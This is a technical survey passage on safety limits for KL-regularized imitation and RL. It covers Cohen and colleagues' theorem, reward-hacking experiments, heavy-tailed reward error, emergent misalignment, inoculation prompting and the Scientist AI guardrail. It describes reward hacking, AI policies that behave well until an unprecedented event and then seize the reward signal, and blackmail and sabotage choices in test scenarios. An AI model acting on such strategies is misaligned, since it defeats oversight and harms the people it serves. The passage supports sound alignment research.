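More data may not shrink the imitator's mistaken one in 1,000 to zero, and Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows why. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that includes every computable predictor and gives a predictor with a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The imitator conditions on a long record of trusted people's actions. A separate agent maximizes a utility function, such as the sum of its rewards, while keeping its total KL from the imitator below a limit.

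Now suppose an event $E$ happens that never occurred in the record. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and afterwards predicts a plan with near-maximal utility.
2. The variant needs $\Delta$ extra bits of code to recognize $E$, compute the utility, and search for a plan that comes close enough to the maximum. Its prior weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
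3. The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a variant, so when $E$ happens the variants together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior weight.

The imitator therefore assigns every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the near-optimal plan assigns it. The log-ratio of the plan's probability to the imitator's is then at most $\Delta\log2$, so the plan's KL from the imitator is at most about $0.69\Delta$ nats. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the KL is at most 69 nats in total, or an average of 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. The agent can imitate people until $E$ happens and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

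The proof holds regardless of what the people would really do after $E$. More data helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they have occurred, and there are always more simple events to come. For example, reaching step $T$ is an unprecedented event, and it is a simple one if $T$ has a short description, as some enormous numbers such as $10^{100}$ do. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It is eventually smaller than even $\log\log\log t$, where $t$ is the length of the record. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

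The theorem is about high utility. It implies harm only if, as Cohen and colleagues assume, the reward is imperfect and the only way to keep it near its maximum is to do something people would not want, such as taking control of the reward signal. Under that assumption, better optimization makes things worse, because the best policy within the limit scores at least as well as the plan in the proof.

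Limiting a different measure of distance does not avoid the problem. The plan's probabilities are never more than $2^\Delta$ times the imitator's, so a limit of that size on the ratio would still allow the plan, as would a limit of $0.69\Delta$ nats on any Rényi divergence. Total variation is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if only total variation is limited, the policy raises the probability only of utility-maximizing actions, even when the imitator is perfect.

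### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was nearly state of the art in 2024. The base model played a student in a chat, and the trained policy played the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The researchers had trouble tuning a fixed KL penalty, because it either had no effect on the policy or kept it from starting to learn. They therefore built the policy so that its KL divergence from the base model could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

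With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it could not force complete silence, but it used almost all of them moving towards it. Most of the nats were used in the first few messages. After that, the base model predicted further silence, so continuing used few more, much like the one-time penalty in the theorem.

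When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. Doubling the length of the episodes without changing the total budget halved the KL available per token. Empty messages were then about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

These results support the theorem only partly. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain even if the base model shows it only once in 22,000 episodes, so a large change in behaviour is unsurprising. The crucial claim, that the base model made silence more likely than real people would, rests on a judgement of plausibility. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They also point out that silence was simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, so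 the experiment does not test whether near-optimal plans are simple. In the 2025 published version, Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

Even with a perfect imitator, error in the reward would be a second problem. Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, their result implies that the mean measured reward can be arbitrarily large even with a vanishing KL.

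To construct a policy that exploits this, pick a high score $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. Those outputs each score more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. If the base model scores above $t$ with probability $p_t$, the KL is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

With heavy tails, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL approaches zero as $t$ rises. In the earlier example with a tail of $1/t^2$, a KL of 0.00015 nats raised the mean harm from 2 to 22. If those numbers are measured reward instead of harm, and true utility lies between 0 and 1, average utility changes by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues call this large rise in reward with almost no change in utility catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

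Exact inference gives no protection when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the normalizing constant $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$. The target posterior then doesn't exist, so none of its five guarantees applies. A real model's texts are limited in length, so it can write only finitely many of them, which keeps $Z$ finite. But a few extreme scores can still dominate $Z$, as the nonsense sentence with a mistaken score of 100,000 did.

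Light tails allow a much better result. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, lowering $\beta$ makes the optimal policy's average utility grow without limit. This result depends on independence. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normally distributed with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors, so selecting for them never raises average utility above about 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why too much optimization reduced true quality in earlier experiments with small reward models.

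To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for high-scoring texts by repeatedly changing tokens. The best text they found scored only 1.9 above the Llama model's average, and its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. Giving this text as 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These reward models showed no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the researchers measured the tails of the total reward rather than of its error.

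### Tighter limits and bounded rewards

Limiting a stricter measure of distance than KL can prevent the heavy-tailed failure. The shift in the example has a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 100, which is equivalent to 4.6 nats of Rényi divergence at order 2. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that limiting the Rényi divergence at any order above 1 keeps the gain in measured reward finite if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to constants, for some positive $\theta$. Many heavy tails meet this condition, but power laws such as $1/t^2$ do not.

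Zhang and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards from a small reward model. They used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, as a proxy for true quality. Common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10, which kept the ranking of answers. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off.

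In a second experiment, optimization produced the extreme rewards by itself. The researchers trained a model to find token patterns, possibly nonsensical as text, that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrated. The upper tail of rewards was heavier under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties. A separate reward model's score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but levelled off under the Rényi penalties. The comparison partly reflects how strict the penalties were, because with $\beta$ fixed at 1, the higher-order Rényi penalties were at least as large as the KL penalty for the same policy.

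Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. An answer must be drawn to be returned, so it can become at most $n$ times as likely as under the base model. This limit requires no training and holds however extreme the rewards are.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper suggested penalizing KL at several scales, such as on summaries as well as on tokens, because strange texts may also look strange in summary. But by the data-processing inequality, the KL between summaries cannot exceed the KL between the full texts. The extra penalty therefore adds protection only if the limit on summary KL is tighter than the limit on full-text KL.

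None of these limits requires the imitator to be Bayesian, so they still hold when it only approximates Bayesian inference. But they protect people only if the imitator gives disastrous plans a low enough probability. If it gives such a plan a probability of one in a million, best-of-16 sampling keeps the chance of choosing that plan below 16 in a million. If it wrongly gives the plan 1%, the same sampling can raise the chance to almost 15%. For the Solomonoff imitator, a limit has to be tight compared with $\Delta$ to exclude the plan used in the proof, and a limit that tight may also exclude much of the useful behaviour that training is meant to add.

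Bounding the reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart, whatever the imitator is, because a small KL can change the average of a bounded score only slightly. The bound has to apply to the reward for each answer. Kwa and colleagues warn that if only the average reward is capped, the KL of near-optimal policies goes to zero, and so does the gain in utility. Clipping can also distort the goal. For example, a trading agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both are clipped to the same reward. Bounding rewards also doesn't get around the imitation theorem, which already assumes a utility between 0 and 1.

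### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is to change the imitator. They use the design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to act. Suppose one model predicts that the person will reply 90% of the time, wait 10% and never delete the files, while another predicts 80%, 15% and 5%. The imitator then replies 80% of the time, waits 10%, never deletes the files, and asks the person to act the remaining 10%.

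If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy's KL divergence from the person is then no larger than its KL divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all models that are at least as likely, itself included. If the true model has prior weight $w$, it stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million, that probability is at least 99%.

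The known guarantee about how often the imitator asks is very weak. With $|A|$ possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is at most

$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so the asking probability must eventually fall towards zero. But for two actions and the values above, the bound is about $5\times10^{31}$, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any real deployment would last. In a toy problem with about half a million possible models, Cohen and colleagues found that the imitator asked far less often than this bound allows, about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each.

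The safety guarantee survives approximation only if the approximate set still contains the true model, or at least one that never gives an action more probability than the person does. Adding a wrong model can only lower the imitator's probabilities, so the imitator may ask for help more often but is no less safe. Leaving out the true model can be dangerous. For example, if five neural networks trained on the same data all give a 1% probability to something the person would never do, their minimum is also 1%. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble as a possible step, but hesitate to endorse it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant mode of the posterior.

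*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that works with any collection of models whose output probabilities can be computed. It picks one of $k$ models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. It abstains after a set number of rejections. With five models and $s=3$, it never returns an output to which only two models assign nonzero probability. The method needs no posterior, so approximate inference does not invalidate it, but it cannot detect a fault that all the models share.

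A newer proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), uses an open-minded prior to make an agent cautious. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is very large. When a simple unprecedented event happens, some hypotheses predict a reward of $-L$ at every later step. If these hypotheses hold a share $s$ of the posterior, the agent's expected reward is at most $1-(L+1)s$. A trusted mentor takes control whenever the expected reward is $-1$ or lower. If $s$ is one in a million, an $L$ of two million is enough to give the mentor control. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that with a large enough $L$, the agent's own optimization is never the first to trigger a given simple event. The agent also avoids beneficial novelty, and the exact agent cannot be computed.

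### Whether a worse approximation could be safer

The theorem about Solomonoff induction depends on hypotheses in which people behave normally until $E$ and then follow a reward-maximizing plan. If a neural network can't represent such a hypothesis, or training never finds it, the network could give the plan far less probability than exact inference would. If that probability were $2^{-1000}$ instead of $2^{-100}$, making the plan certain would take a KL divergence of 693 nats instead of 69, which a limit of 100 nats would prevent. A family gap or an optimization gap in the imitator could therefore make the KL limit safer. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers who want an imitator for this purpose should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

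Approximation errors do not reliably make dangerous behaviour less likely. Networks can assign too much probability to simple patterns, and under Mixtral, staying silent incurred little penalty once silence had begun. An error that excludes a strange plan may also exclude a rare but sensible human response. Any protection may weaken as models improve, because better approximations of Solomonoff induction come closer to the limit the theorem describes.

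The same omission would have the opposite effect on the Golden Handcuffs agent. If approximate inference dropped the hypotheses that predict disaster after $E$, the expected reward would stay high and the mentor would not take over.

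## Post-training read as evidence about a character

Cohen and colleagues' imitator weighs hypotheses about the person it copies. Two accounts of language models apply the same idea to fine-tuning, also called post-training, and treat each training example as evidence about who is speaking. If these accounts are right, developers can predict how training on an example will generalize by asking what kind of character would give that answer. Some of these predictions hold only if training performs actual Bayesian conditioning, while others hold for almost any training that pushes the model towards more likely characters.

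### From predicting text to selecting a character

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of what a data-collection process would record from the world, much like predicting a camera's next frame. To predict well, the model must represent hidden facts behind a text, such as who wrote it and when. A prompt then works as an observation. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then the heading of a report dated a year later, the model must infer what happened in between.

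Their conditioning hypothesis is that fine-tuning can condition a model the way a prompt does. Supervised training, or reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, would then produce a conditional of the pretrained distribution. For reinforcement learning, they rely on the equivalence between the penalized optimum and a posterior. They are unsure whether models trained on human feedback are best described as predictors. They also stress that a developer can condition only on observations, so training can select answers that look honest but cannot select directly for honesty.

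Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to characters. On their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example with request $x$ and answer $y$, they ask what sort of character would say $y$ in response to $x$, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. They also describe a stricter view, on which fine-tuning reweights hypotheses about the speaker roughly as Bayes' rule would, but consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

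### The update worked out

Suppose the Assistant is either benign ($B$) or malicious ($M$). After an answer $y$ to a request $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M\mid x,y)}{P(B\mid x,y)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(y\mid x,M)}{P(y\mid x,B)}.$$

Suppose the malicious character starts with a probability of 0.1% and answers ordinary coding requests with insecure code half the time, while the benign character does so by mistake 1% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 4.8%, two to 71%, and three to 99.2%.

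Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class. If both characters comply 90% of the time, the factor is 1 and the probability of malice stays at 0.1% after any number of examples. But if the malicious character complies 95% of the time and the benign one 80%, fifty examples raise the probability of malice to 84%. Under exact conditioning, asking for insecure code prevents the shift toward malice only if some benign character complies as readily as the malicious one.

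The result changes if we add a third character that is malicious about code and benign about everything else. Suppose its prior probability is one in a million, and a helpful chat answer is half as likely from the fully malicious character as from either of the other two.

| Training examples | Benign | Malicious everywhere | Malicious only about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 insecure answers to ordinary requests | practically 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
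| The same 20, plus 20 helpful chat answers | practically 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20 insecure answers to users who asked for them | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

With the mixed data, perfect inference selects a character that would pass any test unrelated to code. Training also never changes the odds between a sincere character and one that behaves well only during training, because both fit the training data equally well, as do the paired programs in Cohen and colleagues' proof.

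### Insecure code and its after-effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples that answered Python requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Neither models trained on secure answers to the same requests nor models trained on insecure answers that users had asked for, for a legitimate purpose, became broadly misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

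The character account explains both the effect and the controls. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect in several domains besides code, using 6,000 questions in each, and found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This fits the character account because a subtle error suggests an intent to mislead, while an obvious one might be a joke. According to Marks and colleagues, the same research found a feature inside GPT-4o that controls the misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The training seems to have strengthened a representation of character that the model already had.

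Another result fits this account less well. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by training it to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model associates even these answers with malign intent. That may be true, but few people would have predicted it, and an account that could explain either outcome gains little support from the one that occurred.

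In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of diluting bad training data. They mixed insecure code with helpful chat answers in various proportions and asked the trained models eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. GPT-4o trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%. These results are close to the prediction in the table's second row.

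The same pattern appeared with recipes. Models trained on a mix of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes generally behaved well. But when 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who said they were bored on a fishing trip, and never to a user bored on a road trip. Exact conditioning would not have prevented this, because a character whose malice depends on the context explains the mixed data best.

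On some individual questions, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share increased further. Six training runs at each of three key proportions ruled out chance as the explanation. The two-character calculation can't produce this fall, because in it more insecure code can only make malice more likely.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

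Inoculation prompting is a technique based on the third row of the table. Developers who must train on flawed data add an instruction that requests the flaw, then remove it when they use the model. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. When tested without the sentence, the resulting models were much less misaligned than models trained on the same data without it, and they still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code.

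The prompt's meaning affects how well it works. For insecure code, a prompt that described the subtle errors worked, while a similarly worded prompt that left them out did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters with the prompt "You are Bob", and it learned to use capitals but not to speak Spanish. A matching experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

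*Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the technique in four settings. In one, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained Qwen model nevertheless solved more problems properly than it had before training. Prompts that more strongly produced the bad behaviour before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons.

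They explain the effect without Bayes' rule. Training raises a trait to the level that the training data reward. If a prompt already produces most of that level, the model has little left to learn, and only what it learns carries over to use without the prompt. Suppose the data reward a trait at 80 on a scale of 100 and the untrained model shows it at 10. Training without the prompt raises it to 80. With a prompt that already produces 70, training adds only 10, and if that gain carries over fully, the model ends at 20 without the prompt. Inoculation is therefore weak evidence for conditioning, because a much simpler mechanism also predicts it.

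Neither explanation accounts for everything. None of the prompts made the untrained Qwen model hard-code its answers, yet some inoculated it well. In a test of flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." made the prompt far less effective.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, all 90 in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model gave Hitler's 31% of the time. Adding an inoculation prompt during training, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", almost always removed this behaviour, but using the same prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also produced substantial rates. If the model were inferring a character, that instruction should have made role-playing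 less likely, so the model seems to have linked the behaviour to the prompt's wording. With a different inoculation prompt, far fewer test prompts triggered the behaviour. The researchers present the results as illustrations of what can happen.

The educational control was also less clean than it first looked. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, compared with 0.3% for the corresponding GPT-4o models.

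### A tilt in the right direction

How little of Bayes' rule do these results require? Consider a model that predicts each answer by averaging the two characters' predictions, with weight $w$ on the malicious one. Suppose training can change only the log-odds, $\ell=\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. Bayes' rule adds $\log\frac{P(y\mid x,M)}{P(y\mid x,B)}$ to $\ell$. Differentiating the log-probability of $y$ shows that a gradient step adds

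$$\eta\,(w_y-w),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w_y$ is the probability of malice that Bayes' rule would give after seeing $y$.

The two changes always have the same sign. Gradient training therefore makes malice more likely after unrequested insecure code, and does not change its probability when both characters would have complied equally often. This pattern is enough to explain the main findings on emergent misalignment and inoculation.

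A gradient step can change the probability of a character much less than a Bayesian update would. In the earlier example, one insecure answer should raise the probability of malice from 0.1% to 4.8% under Bayes' rule, but a gradient step with $\eta=1$ raises it only to about 0.105%. Under gradient training, a rare character gains probability slowly at first, however strong the evidence for it.

The order of the examples also affects gradient training, because each step depends on the current $w$. If training starts from even odds and uses ten examples that favour malice by 50 to 1 and ten that favour the benign character by 50 to 1, exact conditioning returns to 50% in any order. With $\eta=1$, gradient training ends with malice at 13% if the benign examples come last and 87% if they come first. Real networks have billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but the example shows that the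 result can depend on order even when every training step moves in the right direction.

### Whether the last lesson wins

Dubiński and colleagues provide some evidence that the order of training data matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat answers. Under the coding prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 22% to 25% for models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. A model that conditioned exactly would give the same answers whether it was trained on the examples together or in sequence.

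The difference also doesn't fit inference about a character. A benign character and one that is malicious only about code are equally likely to give helpful answers to chat questions that don't involve coding, so exact conditioning on any number of those answers would leave the odds between the two characters unchanged. The drop looks more like forgetting, in which later training overwrites what earlier training taught. Forgetting happened to help here, but it could equally erase the effects of earlier safety training.

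The comparison is rough because the two experiments may use different amounts of data and neither includes a run with the chat answers first. After the later training, the model appeared aligned without the coding prompt, but with the prompt it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a small Claude model on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act), then on chat answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on requests that test harmlessness. The benefit of the documents persisted to the end. But the final stage also rewarded good behaviour, so it put little pressure on the model to unlearn what the documents had taught it. The experiment shows that the effects of earlier training can survive further training in the same direction, which is a weaker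 property than order independence.

### How far a lesson spreads

Conditioning also determines how fast evidence should add up. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude models in fictional scenarios that offer an AI agent an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did not choose that option, and the rate fell only to 15%.

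If each of those examples had been 1% more likely from a good character than from a bad one, exact conditioning would have multiplied the odds of good character by about $10^{43}$. A defender of conditioning can reply that these examples are weak evidence about character. Many assistants might not take the bait, including some that never consider it, and an assistant that behaves well only in scenarios of this type fits the data perfectly.

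The next experiment supports part of that reply. Kutasov and colleagues generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about an AI's role in the world, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still declined the bait but now usually explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best of these datasets cut the rate to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The account predicts the direction of this result, because reasons are better evidence about a character than a bare refusal is.

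A dataset in which the assistant advises users facing ethical dilemmas worked just as well with only 3 million tokens, even though it looked nothing like the test. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

Training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in the scenarios. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to misbehave if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of what it had learned seems to have been tied to the name.

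Lindsey (2026), who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, reported in the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Exact conditioning can produce either narrow or broad generalization, depending on how much prior weight goes to characters whose behaviour varies with context. A developer would need to know those weights to predict which will occur, and nobody has measured them.

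Developers can try to change the weights instead. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on constitutional documents and fictional stories about admirable AIs before its chat training, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail. In Bayesian terms, they made good AI characters more probable before chat training provided the rest of the evidence.

### How much of the behaviour belongs to the character

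Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on what, besides the Assistant character, might drive an AI assistant's behavior. At one end, the underlying model resembles an operating system that runs a simulation. It has no goals of its own, and any apparent goals belong to a simulated character. The strict conditioning view implies this. At the other end, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could drop it in unfamiliar circumstances. People often call this agent a shoggoth, after a fictional monster.

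An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system deceives users even though no character in it is lying, so a search for a dishonest character would find nothing.

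Several observations count against strict conditioning. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude tends to favour and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads", which led to the favoured task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. How a user's coin lands doesn't depend on the Assistant's character, so exact conditioning on evidence about that character would have left those odds unchanged.

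Other oddities are more ambiguous. Models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, contradicted themselves about simple sums, and complied with harmful requests after a string of near-gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the simulator, much as a character can make a mistake because the author doesn't know better. They may be right, but this explanation makes the account harder to refute, since a critic has to show that a strange answer came from something other than a poor simulation.

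Conditioning also cannot produce a character that has zero probability under the pretrained model. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that post-training mostly reuses what the pretrained model already contains. In one comparison, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 1% of the internal features they examined were specific to the post-trained model. But even a small share of new features could matter, and Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. Reinforcement learning has also trained randomly initialized networks, which had no characters to select from, to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

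Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters to explain much of an assistant's behaviour. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and adapting an existing character is probably easier for a network than building a new kind of agent. Outside the dialogue format, post-trained models usually continue text much as pretrained ones do, which is evidence against a strong hidden agent. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up post-training, though they informally judged that the large increase in post-training during 2025 had not made the persona model worse at predicting behaviour.

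## The Scientist AI safety argument with an imperfect predictor

The Scientist AI proposal is to build a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no character or goals of its own, whereas the persona accounts concern which character training has selected. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed a formal safety argument for it. The argument relies on a posterior over hypotheses about the world. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly, so the argument has to hold for a predictor that only approximates it.

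### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Given a context $x$ and a statement $y$ that is either true or false, such as "it will rain in Montreal on a certain day", the predictor returns a probability $Q(y\mid x)$ that the statement is true. Its target is $P(y\mid x)$, the probability that exact Bayesian inference would give, starting from a broad prior over causal models of the world and conditioning on a fixed dataset.

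The dataset separates facts from claims. If a web page says that the Earth is flat, the dataset records only that the page says so. It records direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proved theorems as facts. Whether the Earth is flat is a separate, unobserved variable, which training has to estimate as a possible explanation of what people write. A developer can therefore ask the predictor whether a claim is true, instead of what a person would write next. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other unobserved statements that might bear on a question, and the predictor can average over them. The design does not start from a pretrained language model, because such a model learned from text that did not separate facts from claims.

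Training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Without this restriction, a predictor could steer events while remaining accurate, because some forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a point moves one step left or right along a line, and the published forecast determines the actual chance of a step to the right, which stays between 25% and 75%. A predictor could drive the point towards +5 with accurate forecasts by making a step to the right more likely when the point is below +5 and a step to the left more likely when it is above.

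To exclude such steering, the paper defines consequence-invariance. A predictor is invariant if it gives the same answer to a question before and after any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping left and right in the example. An invariant predictor's pull to the right at $z$ must therefore equal its pull to the left at $-z$. This rules out steering towards +5 but not towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place. The exact posterior is always invariant, since the relabelling changes neither the prior nor the data. A partly trained predictor may make errors that break the symmetry, so the design requires invariance only of the training process.

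Software around the predictor decides what to release. It uses the predictor as a guardrail, which compares the chance of a specified harm $H$ if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer. With $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the guardrail withholds the answer when

$$\mathrm{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{release})-\mathrm{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ge\alpha.$$

If releasing an answer raises the estimated chance of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000, the natural log of that estimate rises by about 2.3. Bengio and colleagues also propose using such a predictor to screen the actions of AI agents. This guardrail is meant to respond to consequences, but developers set its criterion openly and can audit it.

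### Accuracy on the queries that arise in use

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI becomes safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single optimum and more computation brings the predictor closer to it. Better inference could make a KL limit less safe for Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator, but that imitator predicts what people do rather than what is true.

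The formal version does not derive convergence from a training algorithm. Its Assumption 4.13 supposes it. Let $\lambda$ be the distribution of queries that arise in deployment, and let $Q_t$ be the predictor after $t$ steps of training. The assumption is that for some sequence of errors $\delta_t$ shrinking to zero,

$$\lambda\big(|Q_t(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x)|>\delta_t\big)\to0.$$

The share of deployment queries with an error larger than the small threshold $\delta_t$ goes to zero. If the predictor gives a statement more than 99.5% probability when the exact posterior gives it less than 99%, the error exceeds 0.5 percentage points. Once $\delta_t$ falls below 0.5 percentage points, these overconfident cases are all among the queries with errors above $\delta_t$, so their share also goes to zero.

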